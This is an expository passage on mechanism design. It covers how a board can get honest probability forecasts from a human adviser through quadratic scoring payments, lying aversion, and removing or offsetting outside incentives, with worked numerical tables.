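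*Honest Lies*, by Li Hao and Daniel Houser, suggests that some people care more about looking honest than being honest. Participants forecast the roll of a die under a proper scoring rule, and later reported the roll themselves. They could have forecast one number with certainty and then claimed to have rolled it. Most gave forecasts that looked honest, but many then lied about the roll. This is a problem for anyone who relies on shame to keep an adviser truthful, because nobody can see her belief. She can say 70% when she believes 60% and still look honest.

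A dislike of lying can make a modest payment for accuracy much more effective. Suppose the adviser earns 0.2 units of goodwill for each extra percentage point she reports, and telling any lie feels as bad to her as losing 5 units. If she believes 60% and the board pays nothing for accuracy, she gains 8 units by reporting 100%, so she lies. With k = 100, her best lie is 70%, which earns her 2 units of goodwill but lowers her expected payment by 1. The net gain of 1 unit doesn't make up for the discomfort of lying, so she tells the truth. Any k above 20 would keep her honest here, although no finite payment could do so if she didn't mind lying.

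### Allowing for two incentives

Suppose the board pays the quadratic score with k = 100 and hears 70%. At least three advisers could have given this report:

| Adviser | Belief | Report at k = 100 | Report at k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cautious, no outside benefit | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Not cautious, goodwill of 0.2 units per point | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Cautious, no outside benefit | 80% | 70% | 70% |

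If the board subtracts ten points to allow for goodwill, its estimate will be right for the second adviser but 20 points too low for the third. Doubling the payment identifies the adviser who wants goodwill, but it doesn't distinguish the cautious adviser from the honest one who believes 70%. For that, the board would need a separate test, such as asking about events with known probabilities. If a cautious adviser also wants goodwill, the two distortions can cancel out or add up.

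However, a report shaped by two incentives can be much more useful than a report shaped by one. Without the payment, the adviser who wants goodwill would report 100% whatever she believed, which would be easy to interpret because the board would know to ignore it. The payment makes her reports rise and fall with her belief until they reach 100%. The board also sets the payment, so it knows exactly how large one of the two incentives is.

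The added complexity is therefore worthwhile if the payment makes the report depend more on the adviser's belief and the board can estimate the remaining distortion. A payment does more harm than good when the adviser already had little reason to lie, because it could confuse her or give her a reason to hedge, and the bias it was meant to prevent was probably small.

### Removing the original incentive

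The board could instead remove the adviser's reason to exaggerate. For example, it could keep her forecasts from colleagues who reward optimism, or take a manager who rewards it out of decisions about her promotion. If she has nothing to gain from any particular report, she has no reason to lie, even if she is paid a flat fee.

Removing an incentive requires less information than offsetting it. To offset the goodwill with a charge, the board must know how much each extra point is worth to her and notice when that changes. In this table, she always believes the probability is 60%, and the board chose its charge when goodwill was worth 0.2 units per point.

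| Goodwill per extra point | Report with k = 100 | Report with k = 100 and the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 70% | 60% |
| 0.1 units | 65% | 55% |
| None | 60% | 50% |

If the manager who liked optimists leaves and the board keeps the charge meant to offset that preference, the charge will make the forecaster too pessimistic. If the board had instead hidden her forecasts from the manager, it would have nothing to adjust when the manager left.

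Removing incentives can be difficult too. The board has to know which incentives exist, though not how large they are. It may hide her forecasts from her colleagues without realising that she also wants her department to grow. Anonymity can fail in a small team. The hope of promotion may also have encouraged her to study the project carefully, so removing it could leave the board with an honest but poorly informed forecast.

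The board can combine the two approaches by removing some of the goodwill and paying the adviser modestly for accuracy, which also gives her a reason to read the file. Suppose the board can remove only three-quarters of the goodwill. With k = 100, she then exaggerates by 2.5 points instead of ten. To get the same result without removing any goodwill, the board would have to raise k to 400. An honest report of 60% would then earn her 80 units more after success than after failure, instead of 20, which would give a cautious adviser more reason to shade or hedge.

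Some stakes can't be removed. A manager whose division would grow if a project went ahead will want that growth however the board collects her forecast. The board could ask an outsider instead, but the manager may know far more about the project. If the board needs her knowledge, it has to offset her stake or correct her report, and either approach requires extra assumptions.
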